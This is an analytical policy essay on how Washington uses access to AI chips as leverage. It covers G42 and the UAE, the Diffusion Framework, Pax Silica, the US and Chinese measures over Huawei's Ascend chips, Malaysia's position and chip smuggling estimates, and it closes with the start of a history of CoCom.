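The United Arab Emirates (UAE) makes neither advanced chips nor the machines for them, so it has no such exports to give up. The United States instead wants Emirati companies to stop relying on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and wants to ensure that American chips in Emirati data centres are not used for China's benefit. The UAE has cheap energy and a great deal of money, and hopes to become a world centre for AI. It needs advanced chips to do so, and since late 2023 American companies have needed a licence to sell them to it. *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* (Lawfare) argues that Washington therefore has leverage to ask for concessions, because only the United States can currently supply such chips at scale.

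Washington has mostly made offers to the UAE, whereas it mostly threatened the Dutch. But it had restricted the UAE's access to American chips before it offered to ease those restrictions, so the offer is a reward only in Baldwin's sense.

### G42's concessions and what they bought

Most of the bargaining has concerned G42, an AI holding company founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, describes G42's former links to Chinese companies, including Huawei and TikTok's owner ByteDance. In late 2023, weeks after the *New York Times* reported on those links, G42 said it was dropping its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times*.

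In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). G42 removed its Huawei equipment, moved work to Microsoft's cloud and began selling its Chinese holdings. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. The agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. White House adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the deal because it pushed Huawei out.

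Besides the money, G42 got indirect access to chips. Later that year the Biden administration reportedly let Microsoft send chips to a facility in the UAE but barred Chinese users from it (GZERO Media, *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*). Microsoft held the licence, and G42 still had no right to buy chips itself. In January 2025 the same administration issued a rule that capped chip sales to most countries, including the UAE.

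President Trump dropped that rule and visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, when the two governments agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. It provided for a group of data centres with 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*, published by Middle East AI News, cites widespread reports that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until 2027, and perhaps until 2030. In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American data centres.

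The first approval under the framework came six months later, in November 2025, when the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Bloomberg Government, *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions*, 2025). That is 7% of the reported yearly figure for the whole country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and that Commerce acted only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. The approval covered a set quantity, not a yearly allowance, so G42 would need another approval to buy more. By July 2026 only a first batch, of undisclosed size, had arrived.

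The next concession was to allow American monitoring. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". This system would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's computing clusters in breach of US export rules. TNW reports that Helberg called it unprecedented.

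It is unclear how firm this commitment was. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after the two governments met in March, the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system. The department credited G42 with another set of safeguards that was already running. The UAE got no additional chips at this stage, only a renewed American commitment to continued access "with demonstrable security compliance".

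### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the category for America's closest partners. Until then the UAE had been in two BIS groups for countries of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missiles. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs calls the new status "unique". The UAE belongs to none of the four international regimes through which governments coordinate export controls on arms, missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological goods.

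The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), is more selective than news reports suggested. They tended to describe it as giving the UAE free access.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods without a licence | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes | Yes, on conditions | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes, on conditions | None |
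| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Other companies | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | – |

The permission for G42 and Core42 lapses after 270 days unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To keep it, both must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies, so G42 cannot rely on it.

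The rule does not specify what would make G42 American. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of the company. TNW cites a later Bloomberg report of exploratory talks about either bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and nobody has announced a decision.

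According to TNW, each concession won a permission with an expiry date. Only the last permission actually had one, but TNW is right about the general pattern. G42 made changes that it could not easily undo, and in return the United States granted permissions that were limited in quantity or time, or that went to someone else.

The July upgrade, though, appears to be a response to the UAE's security ties with Washington rather than a reward for G42's good behaviour. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also points to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. The Bureau's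 press release ties the chip approvals to the 2025 framework, but chips had moved slowly under that framework for more than a year before the war changed the UAE's standing. A government considering what it would get for dropping Huawei should probably look at that slow period, since it cannot count on a war in which Washington needs its help.

### Access that has to be renewed

Once Nvidia has delivered a chip, the United States cannot easily take it back, so its leverage comes from the chips it has not yet approved. Renewable access ensures that some chips always await approval, and automatic expiry makes the threat to withhold them credible. G42's permission ends unless officials act to renew it. If it had no end date, an official who wanted to withdraw it would have to write a new rule, defend it and anger an ally.

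For the buyer this is a poor basis for investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator spends 10 on land, power lines and buildings for a campus, and will fill it with chips in five yearly batches. Each batch earns 3 after its own costs. With secure access the campus earns 15, for a profit of 5. Now suppose that the operator must renew its permission before each batch after the first, that each renewal succeeds with probability *s*, and that a refusal is final. Expected earnings are then

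**3 × (1 + s + s² + s³ + s⁴)**

At *s* = 0.9 this is 12.3, and the campus is still worth building. At 0.8 it is 10.1, which barely covers the cost of building, and at 0.75 it is 9.2, so the operator should not build. Even an 80% chance of renewal, which may sound like a friendly relationship, makes the investment marginal because the operator needs four renewals in a row.

Besides refusal, the operator risks new demands. Once it has built the campus and installed the first batch, the remaining four are worth 12 to it, whatever it has already spent. It would therefore accept a new demand costing up to 12 to secure them, even though the whole project promised a profit of only 5. An operator that expects this will build less or build elsewhere. G42's first concession weakened its position in the same way. After dropping Huawei and selling its Chinese holdings, it had fewer alternatives when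 Washington asked for monitoring, and fewer still when the question of ownership came up.

There is some evidence that the UAE is hedging. Just Security reports that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has put more money into a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral, and interprets this as a sign that the UAE wants options outside the American and Chinese ecosystems. That is plausible, but a large fund would want some foreign investments anyway, and a French data centre may well run on Nvidia chips too. Satellite images suggest that work on Stargate UAE, the cluster G42 is building for OpenAI, has continued despite the war. So the short permission has not stopped construction, though it may have affected how much G42 is willing to plan.

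A sender could keep its leverage and do less damage by making renewal depend on things the buyer controls. If G42 knew it would keep its access as long as it passed published inspections, it could raise *s* by behaving well. But under the July rule, G42 could pass every inspection and still lose its automatic access in April because its owners are Emirati. It can reapply, but BIS would then decide based on its view of American security and foreign policy interests, which G42 can only partly influence.

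American ownership would take G42 out of this cycle, because the listings for American companies don't expire. It would also put G42 under the same ordinary laws as other American firms, so Washington would have less need for special conditions. But BIS issued the July rule without public notice or comment and put it into effect the same day, and it could change the list just as quickly. The UAE would give up control of its leading AI company for access that is safer than before but that Washington could still revoke.

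### What the inducement was worth, and to whom

Baldwin's point that a successful promise burdens the sender hardly applies here. The UAE pays market prices for the chips and has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The American government spends almost nothing, but it gives up some control over where the chips are and who uses them, and some supply that American buyers might have wanted.

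Permission to buy American chips has also become less valuable to the UAE because the country is now a riskier place to install them. Iranian drones and missiles have struck data centres in the Gulf, and Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE went offline in early March and were still offline in August. Just Security describes a cost model that assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance of 0.5% of the capital spent. On those assumptions, a data centre would probably be less profitable in the UAE than in the United States.

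More broadly, Just Security argues that the United States got little in return for the July upgrade, with no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The Commerce Department would point to the UAE's military support and reaffirmed investment pledges. Those are real benefits, but they have little to do with restricting AI. Emirati officials told the think tank CSIS that they were "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep wider economic ties with both China and the United States (*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*). China was also pressing to strengthen its technological influence in the region. The inducement seems to have changed what one company buys and whom it works with, but it has not led the UAE as a whole to side with the United States over China.

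### The objections about China and about the Trump family

A Chinese company can use American chips without smuggling them by renting computing time over the internet from a data centre abroad. Earlier licences for the UAE restricted such use, and Just Security warned in August that these limits disappeared for buyers who no longer needed a licence. But Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, had said in July that the new status would strengthen AI security, and had called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). BIS notes that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Under its rule, approved buyers also remain subject to the general controls on forbidden uses and users.

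On 19 November 2026 BIS added a control, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anywhere in the world, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on), equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. G42's approval does not override such controls, so this one should apply to G42 too.

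The new control closes much of the legal gap, but enforcing it still requires finding out who is using the chips. A customer may hide its Chinese parent behind a company registered elsewhere. Detection in the UAE therefore depends heavily on whether G42 builds the monitoring system and whether American officials keep access to it once G42 no longer has to apply for each licence.

The other objection concerns the UAE's financial ties to the Trump family. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors linked to the UAE, with Sheikh Tahnoon's backing, put half a billion dollars into the family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. A report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee lists at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. MGX, which BIS promised favourable treatment in the July rule, had used World Liberty's digital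 currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

At the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion of a link, saying it assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, when the United States wants to export its AI chips. Helberg added that G42 had cut its Chinese ties, as far as the department could tell after thorough checks. Nobody has made a finding of improper conduct, and the order of events does not establish that one caused the other. The controversy still affects the bargain, because a later administration or Congress that distrusts how the UAE got its access will be readier to withdraw it, and Emirati planners have to allow for that. Other governments also cannot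 easily tell which of the UAE's many contributions they would have to match.

### The AI Diffusion Framework: a published price

Bargaining country by country takes years, and each deal gives the next country a reason to hold out for better terms. The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) tried to replace such bargaining with general rules. CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces the idea to the Microsoft–G42 deal. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the aim was to give access to companies and countries willing to accept certain safety and security measures.

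The framework sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each remaining country had a limit for 2025 to 2027 equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips, although companies that met American security standards could apply to exceed it. The White House said a government could double its national limit by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States.

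Publishing the terms helps the sender, because a state gains nothing by feigning reluctance if every state in its tier gets the same offer, and it can see in advance what cooperation will bring. But the tiers also grouped countries whose earlier access to chips had been very different. Poland and Estonia, both NATO members, had been able to buy chips without a limit. The framework put them in the middle tier and imposed one, and doubling it would have restored only part of their earlier access. The UAE already needed a licence for every advanced chip, so it might have found a predictable allowance useful, though the allowance was far below the figures it later discussed with President Trump.

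Nobody learned whether the offer would work. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The rule stayed on the books, although many accounts say it was rescinded. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still referred to a "non-enforcement policy" a year later, and the bureau formally removed most of the framework only with its rule of November 2026. The episode gives governments a reason to give such schedules less weight. If a state had begun to align its controls in early 2025 to earn a higher limit, that limit would have ceased to matter within four months.

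### Pax Silica: many members and few duties

Pax Silica is the Trump administration's own attempt at a general arrangement, a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts seven signatories to its declaration at the December 2025 launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (Atlantic Council) puts the number at eleven. The UAE signed on 14 January 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. By August the declaration had 25 signatories.

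Pax Silica more than tripled in size in eight months, which is very quick for a coalition, because its terms make joining easy. CNA's *Questions emerge over how Pax Silica initiative can benefit the Philippines* (2026) notes that the declaration is non-binding. A government that signs gives up no sales and gives China little to retaliate against, so even a faint hope of American investment or chips is enough reason to join. Philippine officials hope for investment. In India, some commentators imagined a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, although the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the State Department had always presented Pax Silica as an initiative about AI.

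There is no clear case of a signatory changing its export controls because of Pax Silica. Japan signed at the launch but kept letting its companies maintain chipmaking machines in Chinese factories, despite American pressure to stop. The UAE's main break with Chinese suppliers came in 2024, well before the initiative existed, and the July rule does not list Pax Silica among the reasons for the UAE's new status.

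Membership has not guaranteed access to chips either. The November 2026 rule introduced licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, a founding signatory, and to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted to China. The rule exempted American-owned buyers, so access again depended on who owned the company. *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (Chen, 2026) describes Washington as increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even at its partners' expense.

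On the day BIS announced the rule, Singapore's ministries said they were looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). Within two days, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to follow up on access arrangements (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Singapore was already investigating suspected chip diversion, so the rule was not its only motive. The offer is not yet a working inspection system, but it concerns a specific duty of a kind the declaration did not impose.

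Pax Silica could add such duties later. Helberg suggested in February that the monitoring system planned for G42 might spread across the coalition. Members that accepted it would let a foreign government see inside their data centres, and probably far fewer than 25 would be willing to do that.

The initiative favors looser rules for AI itself. In June 2026 the State Department published a declaration in which nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). There is no clear case of a signatory rewriting its AI law as a result, and the declaration is non-binding, so signatories could still join a treaty to limit AI development. But if the United States sought such a treaty, it would be asking these governments to accept strict limits after inviting them to declare against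 strict regulation, and they could fairly ask how long the new policy would last.

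## Huawei's AI chips: third countries facing penalties from both Washington and Beijing

The Emirati company G42 gave up its Huawei equipment in return for investment and access to American chips. In May 2025 the United States tried to steer everyone else away from Huawei by warning that any company using its Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, might be breaking American export law. China replied a week later that any company acting on the warning might be breaking Chinese law.

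Earlier American controls limited what Huawei could buy, but this warning threatened its sales. If foreign data centres avoid Ascend chips, Huawei earns less abroad and programmers outside China have less reason to write software for the chips.

### How using a Chinese chip could break American law

The warning relies on General Prohibition 10, a provision of American export law. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, service or use an item covered by that law if they know someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. Like a law against handling stolen goods, it can apply to people who took no part in the original offence.

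BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies this to Ascend chips in four steps.

1. Huawei probably designs the chips with American software, or a factory makes them with equipment derived from American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law then covers the chips even if they never leave China.
2. The designer therefore probably needed an American licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. Huawei's place on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist, is a separate reason for requiring a licence.
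3. Unless BIS granted those licences, making the chip probably involved a violation.
4. Anyone who knows this and uses the chip commits a further violation.

The last step depends on what the user knows, and American export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. BIS stated publicly that there was "a high probability" that making these chips required a licence, which made it much harder for any later buyer to claim not to have known.

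The guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but its presumption covers every Chinese-designed chip above the American performance threshold. BIS promised not to pursue people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do. Other buyers can ask their supplier to confirm that the licences exist, but Huawei is unlikely to have them. *BIS guidance targets PRC advanced computing integrated circuits*, by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that any use of these chips now effectively requires an American licence.

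When BIS announced the guidance, it said in a press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. It removed that phrase within days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The revised wording warned of a risk instead of declaring a violation, but the change did little to narrow the threat. The guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad" and lists imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges among the possible penalties.

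Legally, this extends the product rule, because the United States claims authority over the chip itself, but in practice it works much like a secondary sanction. A Malaysian data centre might buy Ascend chips from a Chinese seller, pay in yuan and break no Malaysian law. American prosecutors could not easily arrest its managers, but BIS could cut it off from American chips and software. That would ruin a company that depends on Nvidia chips, but not one that already can't buy them.

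It is hard to tell how many buyers the warning deterred, because few could have bought Ascend chips anyway. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of them that year and deliver most or all within China. A country loses very little by forgoing a chip it can barely buy. The warning's effect will be clearer if Huawei has large numbers to export.

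### Beijing's reply and the laws behind it

On 21 May 2025 China's commerce ministry said anyone "implementing or assisting in the enforcement" of the American restrictions risked breaking Chinese law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). It cited the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which forbids organisations and individuals to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies and lets the injured party sue for damages. The government can also deny visas to those it holds responsible, freeze their assets in China and forbid business with them.

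The law's reach outside China is less clear. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a legal guide, notes that the law does not explicitly apply abroad but binds foreign companies operating in China. A Malaysian company with a subsidiary in Shanghai therefore has assets and staff that Beijing can reach. For one that only runs data centres in Malaysia, the greater risk is informal retaliation, such as losing Chinese customers.

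Separate blocking rules, also from 2021, let the commerce ministry order companies in China not to comply with a particular foreign measure, much as the EU's blocking statute does. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), a company that disobeys may face a warning, a fine or a correction order, and Chinese parties can sue it for their losses. Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies must obey even if the parent's policy is to follow American sanctions worldwide, but they can ask the ministry for an exemption.

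These rules were only a threat for five years, until the ministry issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese enterprises (Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*). New regulations that spring added restrictions on data transfers and on entering or leaving China. Chinese courts have also accepted several suits for damages this year that Chinese companies brought against foreign business partners (Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*). None of this concerned Ascend chips in particular, but companies now have more reason to believe Beijing's threat than they did in May 2025.

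Washington's threat is easier to enforce than Beijing's. Washington forbids using the chip, which inspectors or journalists can discover. Beijing forbids complying with Washington's ban, so enforcement requires evidence of why a company did not use the chip. A company supplies that evidence itself if it cancels a Huawei contract and cites the American guidance. But if it never orders from Huawei, it can say that it prefers Nvidia's software, which may well be true. Most companies can therefore satisfy the United States without openly defying China, as long as they don't cite the American guidance as their reason. The companies in real difficulty are those that already have Huawei contracts and also need American technology.

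### The 50% rule and the rare-earth controls

In September 2025 the United States tried to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. Until then, BIS had generally treated a subsidiary as a separate company that suppliers could serve unless it was on the list too. Under the new affiliates rule, the restrictions would also cover any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS would add their stakes together, so if one listed company owned 30% of a chip distributor and another owned 25%, the distributor would face the same restrictions as its owners.

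China responded on 9 October with its broadest controls yet on rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that motors and precision machines use. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. For the first time, it also claimed control over some goods made abroad, including magnets, which would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The equivalent American threshold for ASML's EUV machine in 2018 was 25%. Beijing would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips, so a Japanese magnet maker supplying a chip-equipment company could have needed its permission.

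The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia had already come under pressure from both sides. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers and is owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule applied to it at once. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had told The Hague in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. On 30 September, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took the power to block the company's major decisions, citing its own concerns about how Nexperia was run. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished most of its chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production.

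President Trump and President Xi Jinping settled the larger dispute on 30 October 2025 in South Korea. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls. The Dutch government suspended its order over Nexperia in November.

Both suspensions came up for renewal in November 2026, and each government extended its own by only two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) reports that China's extension runs to the same date and covers six notices from October 2025, including those on foreign-made goods. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said two months would give the sides more time to negotiate, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce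 by 2 months* (2026).

| Measure | What it covers | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | Companies at least 50% owned by listed ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls of October 2025 | More rare earths, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
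| China's controls of April 2025 | Licences for seven other rare earths | In force |

The seven elements in the last row include dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets for cars and missiles. Exporters still need a licence for each case (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), so China keeps some of its leverage during the truce.

The episode gives third countries a reason to doubt American threats as well as promises. The affiliates rule would have closed a common route for evasion, and the United States gave it up to keep its supply of minerals. A distributor that dropped its Chinese-owned customers in October 2025 would have seen less cautious rivals keep theirs. In the earlier notation, China could lower *p* by retaliating against the United States itself.

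The truce also left Washington free to pressure other countries. BIS published its new chip rule for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries about a week after the extensions. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They spoke warmly of each other but left their disputes over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

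### Malaysia between two suppliers

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its data centres depend mainly on American chips, and Google has a $15 billion project there. But Chinese companies are also important investors and tenants, and one of the country's two 5G networks uses equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

On 19 May 2025, six days after the Ascend guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026 as part of a national AI system. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, quickly cited this as proof of Huawei's advance. The next day the minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The trade ministry said the project was a private venture that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold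 no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

The timing suggests that the American warning worked, though a junior minister may simply have announced something the cabinet had not approved. In either case, Malaysia gave up very little. It stopped promoting Ascend chips but did not impose a ban, which would have provoked Beijing.

In early July 2025 the press reported on a draft American rule that would restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice. Washington did not issue the rule that year. In October Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that included commitments on export controls, and China's commerce ministry responded by expressing "grave concerns".

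The permit only delayed US restrictions, since BIS included Malaysia in its licence rule of November 2026, sixteen months later. A government that tightens its own rules to avoid a penalty may conclude that it should have asked for a firmer promise first.

Malaysia nevertheless cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply, but said Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). A deputy minister promised to review chip shipments with customs' help (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). After Washington blacklisted the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November, Malaysia ordered the operators of all 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with them.

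On 1 December Johari admitted to parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips, and said they had asked the United States for a list. He asked, "How do they expect us to enforce" without one? The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that customs and regulators lacked complete records of Nvidia's customers.

Malaysia's 2025 permit rule covered chips leaving the country, but officials had no full record of the chips that had arrived, so they could not tell when some were missing. Smugglers were also unlikely to apply for permits. Malaysia had formally joined the restriction but could not check whether companies complied. A list of importers would probably improve compliance more than another threat.

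On the same day, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set a limit on this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, including a requirement to export them only to the United States, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The November rule covers chips shipped to Malaysia's data centres rather than chips made there, but Malaysia's position on both is consistent, in that it lets Washington set terms for American companies and technology but refuses to turn away Chinese investors.

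Malaysia's behavior mostly reflects what it stands to lose. It would lose a great deal without American chips and little without Ascend chips, so it yields to Washington on chips. Excluding Chinese investors, by contrast, would be expensive and would invite retaliation, and nobody has offered to compensate Malaysia for doing so.

### How many chips reach China through third countries

Customs records don't accurately show smuggled chips, so estimates vary widely. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even that number would be important, because it is not far below the 200,000 Ascend chips that BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025, and Nvidia's best chips are more powerful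 than Huawei's.

Court cases establish less, but on firmer evidence.

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The government put the value of the servers at about $390 million and said that they had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. It did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.
- In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.
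- In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. A Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of its servers, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

If a server costs roughly $40,000 per chip, $510 million would buy about 13,000 chips. One alleged operation lasting a few weeks would therefore involve more chips than the lowest estimate for all of 2024. This makes the bottom of the range look too low, at least for 2025, but it does not confirm the middle of the range.

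The Megaspeed affair involves larger sums and more uncertainty. The company recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts from export to China, including deals with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026); the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). At the same rough price, that would buy more than 300,000 chips. But the contracts don't show whether the hardware was delivered or where it went, so the sum is not an estimate of smuggling.

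Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) gives more direct evidence that restricted chips reached China. It reports that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Megaspeed has denied evading export controls. The United States blacklisted the company citing a "significant risk" of diversion, but did not state that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes.

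A licence requirement for a whole country is harder to evade through front companies than a blacklisting, but it also burdens local companies that have done nothing wrong. The United States used both in November 2026, which gave Malaysian companies a reason to want better enforcement, because they now lose access when others smuggle. That incentive can last only if BIS eases the requirement when enforcement improves.

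### American pressure against regulation

On 25 August 2025 President Trump also said that countries with digital taxes, or with rules on online services and markets that he considered discriminatory, would face additional tariffs and limits on exports of American chips unless they removed these measures.

Such threats can succeed. Two months earlier, Trump had broken off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. It had a great deal to lose from a trade war and relatively little revenue at stake.

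The EU held out longer. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. A visa ban does almost no harm to the EU as a whole, but it may make individual officials and campaigners more cautious.

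A government considering limits on its own AI industry therefore has to consider that the retaliation it expects, *r*, might come from the United States, even if the limits have nothing to do with China. Using chip access to fight digital taxes also makes that access a weaker reward for following export controls, because a country could enforce every control on Chinese buyers and still lose access to chips in a tax dispute.

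In November 2025, three months after Trump's threat, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The timing is poor evidence that the threat caused the delay, because European companies had been asking for more time and the technical standards they needed to comply were late. American pressure may have strengthened their case, but no public evidence shows that it changed the law.

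## CoCom: Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

The United States organised a technology embargo against a rival before the chip controls. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies withheld goods from the Soviet bloc, and also from China, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The allies agreed that any member could block another member's sale, a rule that has no equivalent in today's chip controls.

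### How the committee worked

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members had a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, which suited governments that preferred not to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade, as Lind and Mastanduno explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025).

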